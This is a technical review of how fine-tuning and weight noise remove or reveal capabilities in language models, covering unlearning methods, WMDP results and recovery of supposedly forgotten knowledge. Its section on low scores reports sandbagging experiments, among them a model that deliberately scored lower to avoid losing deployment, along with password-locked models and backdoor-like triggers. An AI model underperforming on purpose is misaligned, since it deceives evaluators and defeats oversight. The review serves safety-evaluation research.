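# Weight noise and fine-tuning as tools for removing or revealing capabilities in language models

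## What it means to hide or remove a capability

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how signals inside the model combine. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the predictions are good. Facts, languages and skills such as programming are all stored in the same set of weights, and there is no record of which weight holds what.

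Anyone who has a model's weights can keep changing them. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Each step computes the loss, a measure of the model's error on those examples, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Adding weight noise means adding a random number to each weight, which requires no examples. Either method can make a capability disappear from a model's test results or reveal one that earlier tests missed.

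People want to remove capabilities from models mostly because they worry about misuse. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Unlearning goes further by changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The developer supplies a forget set, examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, examples of what it should keep. For biology, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, drew the forget set from research papers on PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also built a retain set of ordinary biology papers, but unlearning worked better with Wikitext because its text was less closely related to the forget set and did not reteach the forgotten material.

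How thorough unlearning must be depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download it and fine-tune it or add noise to its weights. Misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of an international scientific assessment released in February 2026. If unlearning only makes knowledge harder to access, a user who has the weights and no time limit may still recover it.

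### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose a model gets about a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test, as it would by guessing. It may never have learned the material. Its knowledge may be suppressed, meaning that unlearning or some other change prevents it from using information it still stores. Or it may be sandbagging, which Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, define as strategic underperformance during an evaluation. They count underperformance as strategic when the developer or the AI system itself brought it about, which excludes accidental failure. They credit van der Weij and colleagues with the first formal account of sandbagging.

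*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with older work on ape language, describes two experiments in which a model hid a capability. In one, researchers prompted a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, but answered correctly under control instructions. In the other, the model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that scoring above 50% would rule out its deployment. It did worse than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Developers can also fine-tune a model to hide a capability. A password-locked model, for instance, imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password.

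Suppressed and sandbagging models both still hold the information, but a sandbagging model may answer well as soon as the prompt changes, while a suppressed one may not answer well under any prompt. The score alone is usually not enough to tell either from a model that lacks the information. But a model that answers hundreds of four-option questions in the required format and gets only 5% right is probably recognising the correct answers in order to avoid them.

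### Removal as the absence of information

Suppression and removal can produce the same behavior, so *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal by what is in the weights. Its example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the correct answer) or 1949. Suppose one model is trained on text from our world and another on text from a world where the year was 1949, and both then go through the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact, the two sets of weights will not differ in any way that depends on the year, though they may still differ because of randomness in training.

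In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely years, the uncertainty about Y is one bit, so weights that fully reveal Y contain one bit of information about it. If the mutual information is zero, an investigator with every weight and unlimited computing power could guess Y no better than by tossing a coin.

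This condition is much stricter than a low test score. A model that answers at random fails it if any analysis of the weights could recover the year. A model that has learned to always give the wrong year also fails, since an investigator could simply reverse its answers. A model trained from scratch on text with no trace of the founding date meets the condition, but Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and repeat pretraining because the datasets are so large.

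The definition covers only questions that are practically impossible to guess, because a model that keeps its general knowledge can still rule out some answers, such as a founding date a million years ago. It is also difficult to apply to skills like coding, because they are hard to divide into independent pieces and check one at a time.

No one can directly compute how much of the information remains in a model's weights, because there is only one world to train on. Researchers can only try to extract it. Deeb and Roger fine-tune an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. If the model recalls the others, that is strong evidence that the information was never removed. Failure is weaker evidence of removal, because they expect that their test might miss facts that were each hidden in a different part of the network. They also grant that making knowledge hard enough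 to reach might be sufficient for safety without full removal, but researchers have found that difficulty hard to measure and have overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

### The WMDP test

Much of the research on unlearning uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published to measure hazardous knowledge and give unlearning methods a common target. The same paper introduced RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on forget-set text. WMDP has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, the questions cover precursors to hazardous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The model's answer is whichever of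 the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, and random guessing scores 25% on average. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology questions and 55.3% on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Their interpretation of low scores assumes that the model is neither suppressing knowledge nor sandbagging, and critics have since questioned how much hazardous knowledge the questions measure.

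### What random noise does to a network

Weight noise is usually Gaussian. Adding it means drawing a separate random number for each of the model's d weights from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of the numbers fall between −σ and σ. If we treat the weights as a single point in d-dimensional space, the noise is a step away from that point. The squares of the d numbers average about σ², so by the Pythagorean theorem the step is about σ√d long.

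If random noise with σ = 0.001 is added to each weight of a model with 8 billion weights, the model moves a total distance of about 89, which is σ times the square root of the number of weights (about 89,400). Along any one direction picked in advance, it typically moves only 0.001. The total distance is much larger because it combines billions of tiny movements at right angles to one another.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, can move the model one unit along a useful direction with a step of length one. For noise to move the model that far along the same direction, σ would have to be about 1, and the whole step would be about 89,400 long. That much noise would make any model useless. Tice and colleagues found that their models became incoherent once σ passed 0.01.

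The average effect of noise on the loss follows from an old approximation, which *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) reviews. Close to the starting point, the change in loss is a slope term plus a curvature term. The slope term is as often negative as positive and averages out to zero. That leaves

expected change in loss ≈ (σ²/2) × tr(H)

The factor σ²/2 is half the average squared movement of each weight. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives, and each entry on its diagonal measures how sharply the loss curves when one weight moves alone. The trace, tr(H), adds up those diagonal entries to give the total curvature. If the trace were 200,000, an invented figure, noise of σ = 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.1 on average, and noise of σ = 0.002 would raise it by 0.4. The approximation drops all higher-order terms, so it holds only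 for small noise.

Test scores change less smoothly than the loss as noise increases. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added noise to Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. Its mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and its general-knowledge score at 0.76 until σ passed 0.0015. They call this flat region a basin. The coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Scores stay flat in the basin partly because these tests mark each answer right or wrong, so a model can lose some confidence without losing points. Chen and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, since inside the basin the model often words its answer differently and still reaches the right result.

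They also used optimisation to find the most damaging direction in weight space. Even the shortest step they tried in that direction made the model lose every ability they measured. Random noise almost never points that way, because a random step in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given direction.

Values of σ from different experiments are hard to compare because the unit varies. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026), which studies image classifiers for analog chips, scales the noise to the largest weight in each filter. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scales it to the spread of the weights before training.

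The same amount of noise also hurts some models more than others, and the evidence conflicts on whether longer training makes a model more sensitive to it. Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens (word fragments) and found that noise of a given size did more harm the longer a model had trained. Chen and colleagues found that basins widen during training and that larger models have larger basins. The two groups measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Springer and colleagues tracked perplexity, a smooth measure of how well a model predicts text, which can worsen while the model still gives the right answers.

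The formula describes an average over many draws of noise, and a single draw can improve a model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, perturbed Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights at σ = 0.001 and found that the larger the model, the greater the share of draws that improved its score on a given task. Draws that helped on one task tended to do worse on others. In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues replied in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that the weights need not change at all. Adding a random bias to a frozen model's output scores, then selecting and voting among the results, did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. A modest gain under noise is therefore poor evidence of a hidden ability, since the best of enough random variants will often beat the original.

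### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning raises a similar doubt, because a model that does well after further training may have had the ability all along or may have learned it from the examples. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, using 18 language models and 26 benchmarks. They split the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's internal activations into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies with the input. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement. They conclude that the original model already had most of the ability and needed only a constant shift in its activations to use it.

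Gröger and colleagues included a letter cipher and a lookup table, both with arbitrary rules that no model could have learned beforehand. The constant part kept 74% of the gain on these tasks, less than on the others. It can evidently store a small table of new facts, so its success does not prove that the original model held the answers. A better check, which they also apply, is whether the gain carries over to items absent from the fine-tuning data. Deeb and Roger's test likewise relies on keeping the facts used for training separate from those used for scoring.

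### Four uses of two tools

Noise and fine-tuning can each remove an ability or reveal one. Fine-tuning removes an ability by training the model away from the forget set, while training on the retain set preserves its other abilities. Noise removes an ability by disturbing the weights that store the knowledge, but because noise is untargeted, the experimenter has to limit the damage to everything else. To reveal an ability with fine-tuning, the tester trains the model on a few examples of the behaviour it has stopped showing and checks how much of the ability returns beyond what the examples contained. Noise can reveal an ability only if whatever makes the model underperform happens to be more fragile than the ability itself, so that some noise level σ disrupts the cause of the underperformance but leaves enough of the ability intact to raise the score.

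## Fine-tuning a model to forget

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on every example. Unlearning has two goals that pull against each other, so most methods minimise a sum:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is computed on forget-set text and the retain loss on retain-set text, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss or a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, because it is not obvious what a model should do with text it has forgotten. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) divides the main approaches into those that reverse the training gradient, reshape the output probabilities, or interfere with the model's internal activations.

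### Pushing the right answer down

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient difference keeps this loss for the retain set and reverses its sign for the forget set:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

Minimising the first term makes the original forget-set text less and less likely. Without the retain term, the method is gradient ascent. *TOFU* (2024) tested the method with and without the retain term on a set of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on these authors, so they knew exactly what the models had to forget. They judged both versions weak and offered them as baselines.

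Because −log p has no upper limit, training can keep lowering the total loss by suppressing answers the model already has almost no chance of producing. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises −log p by 4.6, as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.01, and each training step moves the weights about as far as the last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but they found no reliable pattern in when to stop.

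Their alternative, NPO, adds a brake. It borrows from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses only rejected ones, taken from the forget set. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. Then

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight

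w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1 and w = 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 1, an answer that has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability has a weight of about 0.02 and barely changes the model. As β approaches zero, this down-weighting disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model, the distance of the model's weights from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

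NPO needs a separate retain loss to protect the rest of the model. When the task was to forget 10% of the invented authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that preserved most of the model's general performance and passed a statistical comparison with a model that had never seen those authors. Increasing the weight on the retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss helped the model keep the form of an answer while NPO changed the facts.

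### Making the model uncertain

Lowering one answer's probability says nothing about where the probability goes. A model that was 90% sure of the right answer may become 90% sure of a wrong one, and its uncertainty has not changed. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes this objection to methods that simply reverse the training loss. The natural measure of uncertainty here is entropy,

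H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where the sum runs over all K tokens in the vocabulary. It is highest when every token has probability 1/K.

Maximum-entropy unlearning trains the model towards that even spread at every position in forget-set text. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the forget loss as

L_ME = average over tokens of KL(P_t ‖ uniform) = average of (log K − H(P_t))

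P_t is the model's prediction at position t, and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The model trains with the ordinary loss on the retain set. The forget loss reaches zero once the model gives every token equal probability, so this objective has an end point, unlike gradient ascent.

Yuan and colleagues chose this target because an untrained model, which guesses at random, knows nothing about the forget set. The usual target, a model retrained without the forget set, is less well defined. When they tested such a model on the invented-author questions, GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers to be hallucinations, plausible but false. An unlearned model that resembled it would therefore also give many plausible but false answers.

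Yuan and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget facts about 20 real people. Maximum entropy scored 0.93 on their combined measure of forgetting and 0.49 on questions about other people, down from 0.61 before unlearning. Gradient difference scored nearly as high on forgetting, at 0.90, but performance on questions about other people fell to 0.24. NPO with a retain loss did worse on both, at 0.68 and 0.21. On TriviaQA, a test of general trivia, the original model scored 0.51. Its score was 0.49 after maximum entropy and zero after NPO. The researchers think TriviaQA scores fell because its short questions resemble those in the forget set.

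They also found that NPO can collapse when a developer makes many small deletions one after another. Each round uses the latest model as its new reference, which resets r to 1 and removes the damping on the updates. Keeping the original model as the reference stabilised performance.

A drawback of maximum-entropy training is that much of it goes into evening out the probabilities of tokens the model would never have produced, since most of the vocabulary is irrelevant in any given sentence. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* proposes raising entropy only among the few most likely tokens.

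### Disrupting the activations

RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, does not train on the output probabilities at all. It works on the activations, the list of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token and passes to the next layer. The developer picks one layer and draws a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed throughout training. If h(t) stands for the activations at that layer for token t, and h₀(t) for the same activations in a frozen copy of the original model, the two losses are

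L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

and the total is L_forget + α·L_retain. On forget-set text, the activations for every token move towards the same meaningless vector, whose length is c. On retain-set text they stay where they were. Li and colleagues adjusted only the chosen layer and the two before it, for at most 500 steps. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but they found that the length of the vector did the work and its direction did not matter. Later layers evidently cannot make sense of activations that are much larger than usual.

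They applied RMU to three open-weight models, using biology and cybersecurity forget sets. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, another four-option test, which covers many academic subjects. The table gives percentage scores before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
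| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU was a large improvement on the methods available in early 2024. Of three older methods, the one that most reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score brought it down only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 7 points and removed nearly all its ability to hold a conversation. RMU also lowered accuracy on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had judged too sensitive to publish, by about as much as on the public ones.

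The MMLU averages don't show some of the damage to subjects close to the target. Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to chance level (25.9%) on MMLU's virology questions, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Its college biology score fell only 5 points. Li and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the retain set, Wikitext, which contains little that would teach the model to distinguish ordinary from hazardous virology.

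RMU does not work best on every task. Lee and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model correctly answered 62% of addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. Maximum entropy did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%.

### What RMU does inside the network

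Li and colleagues reported mixed evidence on whether the knowledge was gone. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from a model's activations, did little better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks failed on the unlearned Yi-34B after 2,500 steps, although it succeeded on the original in fewer than 50. But fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored an unlearned model's score, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that changing three layers might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

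The original Zephyr-7B and the version unlearned with RMU process a hazardous question in much the same way up to the layer where RMU acts. At that layer, the unlearned model adds a large vector to its activations, and the two models diverge from then on. The unlearned model's output is often just repeated words or blank lines. Averaging the difference between the two models' activations over a set of hazardous questions gives the approximate direction of the added vector. Blocking the unlearned model from using that direction, with no further training, makes its answers coherent again and recovers about 71% of the lost accuracy on WMDP biology and 45% on cybersecurity.

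The biology result was therefore mostly shallow. The model still had the knowledge, but the added vector kept the model from using it. In cybersecurity, slightly more than half of the loss remained. One unconfirmed hypothesis is that RMU turned neurons that once helped answer these questions into ones that write the disruptive vector, so their original contribution was lost. In either case, the probes missed knowledge that was there, so their failure to find knowledge is poor evidence that it was removed.

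In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare the mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input triggers. Training on the forget set makes the model disrupt its own activations when certain tokens appear. The researchers tested this by replacing one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. This should make the questions no harder, and often easier, but it cut the accuracy of a Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU by 19%. Models unlearned with six variants of NPO and related methods lost 43% on average, so the problem also affects methods that don't target activations.

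Dang and colleagues explain the similarity by treating both kinds of unlearning as noise in the model's representation of forget-set text. By the same approximation used for weight noise, small random noise in the activations raises the loss on average by half the noise's variance times the total curvature of the loss with respect to the activations. They argue that RMU and NPO are much the same, since RMU raises the loss by adding something like noise to the activations and NPO raises it directly. The argument is suggestive at best, because the approximation is for small random noise centred on zero, while RMU pushes activations towards one large, fixed vector. The trigger experiment is better evidence because it does not depend on the approximation.

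Dang and colleagues add more noise, to the activations that serve as targets for retain-set text, so that the model becomes less sensitive to stray forget-set words. This restored about a third of the accuracy that RMU had lost on the altered questions, and a larger share for most other methods. They say that it does not erase the knowledge either.

### Removing a programming language

These experiments leave open whether a more extensive edit could permanently remove an ability. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove Perl from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Perl is a convenient stand-in for a dangerous skill because it is harmless, is similar to skills the model should keep, and is easy to check with tests that a program either passes or fails. The model had four attempts at each of 33 problems and initially solved 93.9% of them. To limit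 side effects, Proud and Fram allowed pass rates in Python and Bash to fall by no more than 10 percentage points each, and the loss on general text to rise only slightly.

The first experiments used RMU on all 36 layers. Perl performance declined slowly for more than 300 training steps, then the share of solved attempts fell from 45.5% (60 of 132) to 11.4% (15 of 132) between steps 367 and 373. This was a single run, so the exact step at which the drop occurred means little, but other runs also showed abrupt losses. With RepNoise, a method that pushes activations on the target text towards random noise, all eight runs had a steep fall within one step, and later checkpoints exceeded the limit on Bash damage.

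Some steepness is expected because one wrong symbol can make a whole program fail. If a program needs 200 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 99.9% of the time will finish it on about 82% of attempts, while one that gets each right 99% of the time will finish it on only 13%. Because a small change in the model's predictions can greatly change how often its code works, the training loss gives little warning of when to stop. Proud and Fram tracked the likelihood the model assigned to correct Perl solutions, and similar declines in likelihood came with very different losses of working code, depending on the method. Accumulated small errors do not fully explain the loss, however. In trial runs that edited several layers spread through the network, the model began to return empty or truncated replies, which suggests that the edit had disrupted its ability to answer at all.

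Editing fewer layers gave more control. When RMU changed only layer 6, Perl performance declined gradually and the failed programs were still recognisably Perl. Proud and Fram compared this with edits to 3, 9, 18 and 36 layers, and to 3 layers drawn at random, with five runs of each. They counted a run as stopping cleanly if at least one saved checkpoint had lost at least half of the original Perl performance, with a margin for error, and stayed within the limits on side effects. All five single-layer runs stopped cleanly, compared with at most two of five for each of the wider edits. The edits also differed in location and strength, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of layers.

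All five models with clean single-layer edits regained at least half of their lost Perl performance after fine-tuning on eight examples. Eight programs can cover only a little of a programming language. A model that still writes good Python may need fewer examples to learn Perl than one that cannot program, but such a fast recovery strongly suggests that most of the models' knowledge of Perl was still in their weights.

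### Why neither broad nor gentle edits work

A gentle edit to remove Perl changes the model at one point and leaves the rest of the network able to write it. The edit does little damage to Python and Bash, but little further training is needed to restore Perl. A broad edit changes more of the network, but much of what it changes is also used for other languages. Loops, variables and text handling are common to all three languages, and there is no reason for a model to store them separately for each.

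The retain set is meant to prevent this damage, but it did not do so reliably. Proud and Fram tried to stop five new all-layer runs during training, as a developer would have to, instead of choosing the best checkpoint afterwards. Three of the five exceeded the limit on Bash damage before they had lost enough Perl. In five more runs, half of the programming examples in the retain set were in Bash, and all five still damaged Bash first. Because the two groups ran separately, the results show only that the extra Bash did not solve the problem, not that it made the damage worse.

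Isolated facts were somewhat easier to remove. For a set of invented facts about film directors, every choice of layers gave at least two clean stops out of five. A fact about one director probably shares less with related facts than Perl does with Bash. But other tests by Proud and Fram showed that facts can reappear when the question takes another form, and that rounding the weights for release partly undoes some gentle edits.

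### Looking for the knowledge before deleting it

If a developer could find the weights that hold only the target knowledge, the conflict would disappear. Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding them, all on models with at most about 2 billion weights.

Two localization methods split weights into simpler components and delete those that matter most for the target. Adversarial parameter decomposition, from the interpretability company Goodfire, failed even on the 34 facts used to fit it, in a model of 67 million weights. Weak deletions left the facts in place, and strong ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. The method sometimes picked the same components for different facts, which suggests that it had not separated them. Targeted parameter decomposition did better on film facts in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting the components it found did less collateral damage than deleting random ones,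 but accuracy on the target facts fell only from 90% to between 66% and 70% before neighbouring facts were affected. RMU, which uses no localization, lowered accuracy by about 70 points, though Proud and Fram did not check whether it stayed within the damage limits when it removed that much.

The third method, PISCES, looks for features, patterns inside a model that correspond to a concept, and edits the weights to erase them. On Gemma-2-2b-it, with Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland as targets, it seemed to succeed where RMU had failed, because fine-tuning restored the knowledge in most of the RMU models but not in the PISCES ones. Proud and Fram then applied the same kind of edit to features chosen at random, and several of those models also resisted recovery, even though they had forgotten less. The resistance may therefore come from the way PISCES changes the weights rather than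 from which features it edits, but the random edits did not match the real ones closely enough to settle the question.

In their last attempt, Proud and Fram targeted the embedding table, which converts each token into the numbers that the first layer receives. In a 67-million-weight model with dedicated tokens for particular people and places, they reset 140 rows of the table, and recall of the associated facts fell to 6%. Copying in the corresponding rows from another model brought recall back to between 77% and 82%. But the copied rows carry some of the information themselves, since they raised recall from 3% to 60% in a comparison model whose training data had left those entities out. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the knowledge was in the rows and how much was in deeper layers. The method would also be hard to apply to ordinary language models, which build most names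 from tokens that many other words share. Of 307 tokens they checked in Qwen3, only one was suitable.

None of the four methods clearly beat an edit made without locating the knowledge first. Proud and Fram attribute this partly to pretraining, which scatters related concepts across weights that serve many purposes. If they are right, better search tools may be of limited help, because there may be no set of weights that holds only knowledge of Perl.

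## Adding noise to the weights to erase knowledge

If no one can find the weights that hold a piece of knowledge, a developer could add noise to all of them, but this rarely removes the unwanted knowledge before damaging the rest. According to the formula for weight noise, small noise raises the loss on each kind of text in proportion to the total curvature for that text. Suppose the total curvature is 300,000 for text on dangerous biology and 200,000 for everything else (both figures are invented). Noise of σ = 0.001 raises the two losses by 0.15 and 0.10, and noise of σ = 0.002 raises them by 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases, so increasing the noise makes the damage larger but no more selective.

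Uniform noise can therefore remove one ability and spare the rest only if that ability was already much more sensitive to noise. The developer has no control over this, and there is no obvious reason why facts about dangerous viruses should be more sensitive than facts about harmless ones.

Collateral damage also seems to make forgetting easier to reverse. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning test. The researchers divided each run at the point where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning usually reversed the forgetting that happened after that point, while the forgetting from before it lasted. A plausible explanation is that further training quickly repairs general damage, which also restores any knowledge that was missing only because of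 that damage. If so, the same should happen when the damage comes from noise.

### Aiming the noise

Noise can be more selective if each weight i has its own noise level σ_i. The approximation then becomes

expected change in loss ≈ ½ × Σ σ_i² H_ii

where H_ii is the curvature for weight i alone. A developer who wants to protect the retain set should put most of the noise in weights where the retain loss is nearly flat.

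Golatkar, Achille and Soatto developed this idea for image classifiers in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019). Their method, Fisher forgetting, estimates how much each weight matters to the retained data from its Fisher information F_i, an average of squared gradients that approximates the curvature. Adding noise to a weight raises the loss on the retained data by about ½F_iσ_i². It also hides what the weight reveals about the forgotten data, and the cost of what remains visible is c/σ_i² for some constant c. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

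σ_i = (2c / F_i)^(1/4)

A weight that matters 10,000 times less to the retained data therefore gets 10 times as much noise.

They tested the method on a network that recognised the faces of ten people. When they made it forget one person entirely, its error on that person's photographs rose from 0 to 100%, the same as in a network retrained without those photographs. Its error on the retained photographs rose only to 0.2%. Forgetting 100 individual photographs was harder. The error on those photographs rose to 17.7%, compared with 29.0% after retraining, and the error on the retained ones rose from 0 to 10.4%. The method also gives an upper bound on how much information about the forgotten data remains. For the 100 photographs, the bound was about 2,600 nats, or 3,750 bits. The true amount may be lower, but the bound is far above the zero that full removal requires.

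Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, applied targeted noise to language models. Their method, GRIN, gives each weight the score

score_i = |forget gradient_i| / (|retain gradient_i| + e)

Each gradient is the slope of the loss on that set with respect to weight i, and e is a small constant that keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the retain gradient is close to zero. With e = 0.0005, a weight with a forget gradient of 0.006 and a retain gradient of 0.001 scores 4. A weight with gradients of 0.02 and 0.04 scores only about 0.5, even though it affects the forget set more, because changing it would do too much harm to the retain set. GRIN adds Gaussian noise to the highest-scoring weights and then fine-tunes only those weights with an ordinary unlearning loss, such as NPO or gradient difference.

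The noise is targeted fairly loosely. In tests on the invented authors from *TOFU*, Anjarlekar and Pombra tried selecting between 20% and 80% of the weights. The selected weights were spread quite evenly across the layers, which fits Proud and Fram's failure to find a separate place where knowledge is stored. The noise mainly prepares the model for fine-tuning. Training has already made the loss low and its gradients too small to drive unlearning well, and the noise is meant to make them larger again.

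The table shows results for Zephyr-7B with NPO as the unlearning loss, in percent. WAGLE is an earlier method of choosing weights.

| Weights changed | Noise | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | no | 45.0 | 58.5 |
| All | no | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| All | yes | 27.5 | 57.4 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | no | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | yes | 29.0 | 56.8 |
| Highest gradient ratio | no | 28.0 | 57.0 |
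| Highest gradient ratio (GRIN) | yes | 26.0 | 57.7 |
| Chosen at random | no | 34.0 | 58.0 |

GRIN had the lowest cybersecurity score, but noise made only a small difference. Adding noise lowered the score by 2 points when the weights were chosen by gradient ratio and by less than 1 point when all weights changed, but raised it by 1.6 points for WAGLE. With 1,987 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point. When Anjarlekar and Pombra used gradient difference instead of NPO, GRIN and plain fine-tuning of all weights both scored 25.2%, and even changing randomly chosen weights gave 26.1%.

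A score near 25% also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, and another GRIN result suggests it may not be. In that test, GRIN was used with a loss that trains the model to decline questions about 10% of the invented authors. The share of its answers containing the key facts fell from 94.8% to 1.5%. But a measure of the probability the model assigned to the true keywords fell only from 0.971 to 0.948, so the model had evidently learned to refuse while forgetting very little.

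Forgetting may still last longer if the edit targets the right weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how well unlearning edits concentrate on weights that matter to the forget set and avoid weights that matter to the retain set. This measure predicted resistance to relearning more reliably than the total distance the weights had moved. It clearly separates selective edits from whole-model edits, but it is poor at ranking whole-model edits against each other. The paper also uses this kind of targeting to prune the model, setting the chosen weights to zero instead of adding noise. However, a narrow edit is not enough by itself, since eight examples were enough to reverse much of the effect of Proud and Fram's single-layer edits.

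### Noise with a guarantee

Certified unlearning uses noise to prove that a model has forgotten particular training examples. Its main motivation is privacy law, which in some places gives people the right to have their data deleted. If a company has already trained a model on the data, deleting the files does not remove their influence on the weights.

The proof compares the unlearned model with a reference procedure that never had the deleted examples. Let P(S) be the probability that the unlearned model's weights fall in some set S of possible weights, and let Q(S) be the same probability under the reference procedure. A method provides (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S,

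P(S) ≤ e^ε × Q(S) + δ

Q(S) ≤ e^ε × P(S) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. With these values, the probability of any outcome under one procedure is at most about 2.7 times its probability under the other, plus 0.00001. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the weights hold no trace of the deleted examples. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data achieves this, but it takes a lot of compute.

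The simplest alternative adds all the noise at once. The developer first scales the weights down, if necessary, so that the whole weight vector has length at most C. The noise then needs a standard deviation of

σ = C × √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With the values above, σ is about 9.7C. Each weight gets noise almost ten times as large as the length of the entire weight vector, so very little of the original model can remain.

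Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many steps of fine-tuning on the retained data. After limiting the length of the weight vector, they repeat the update

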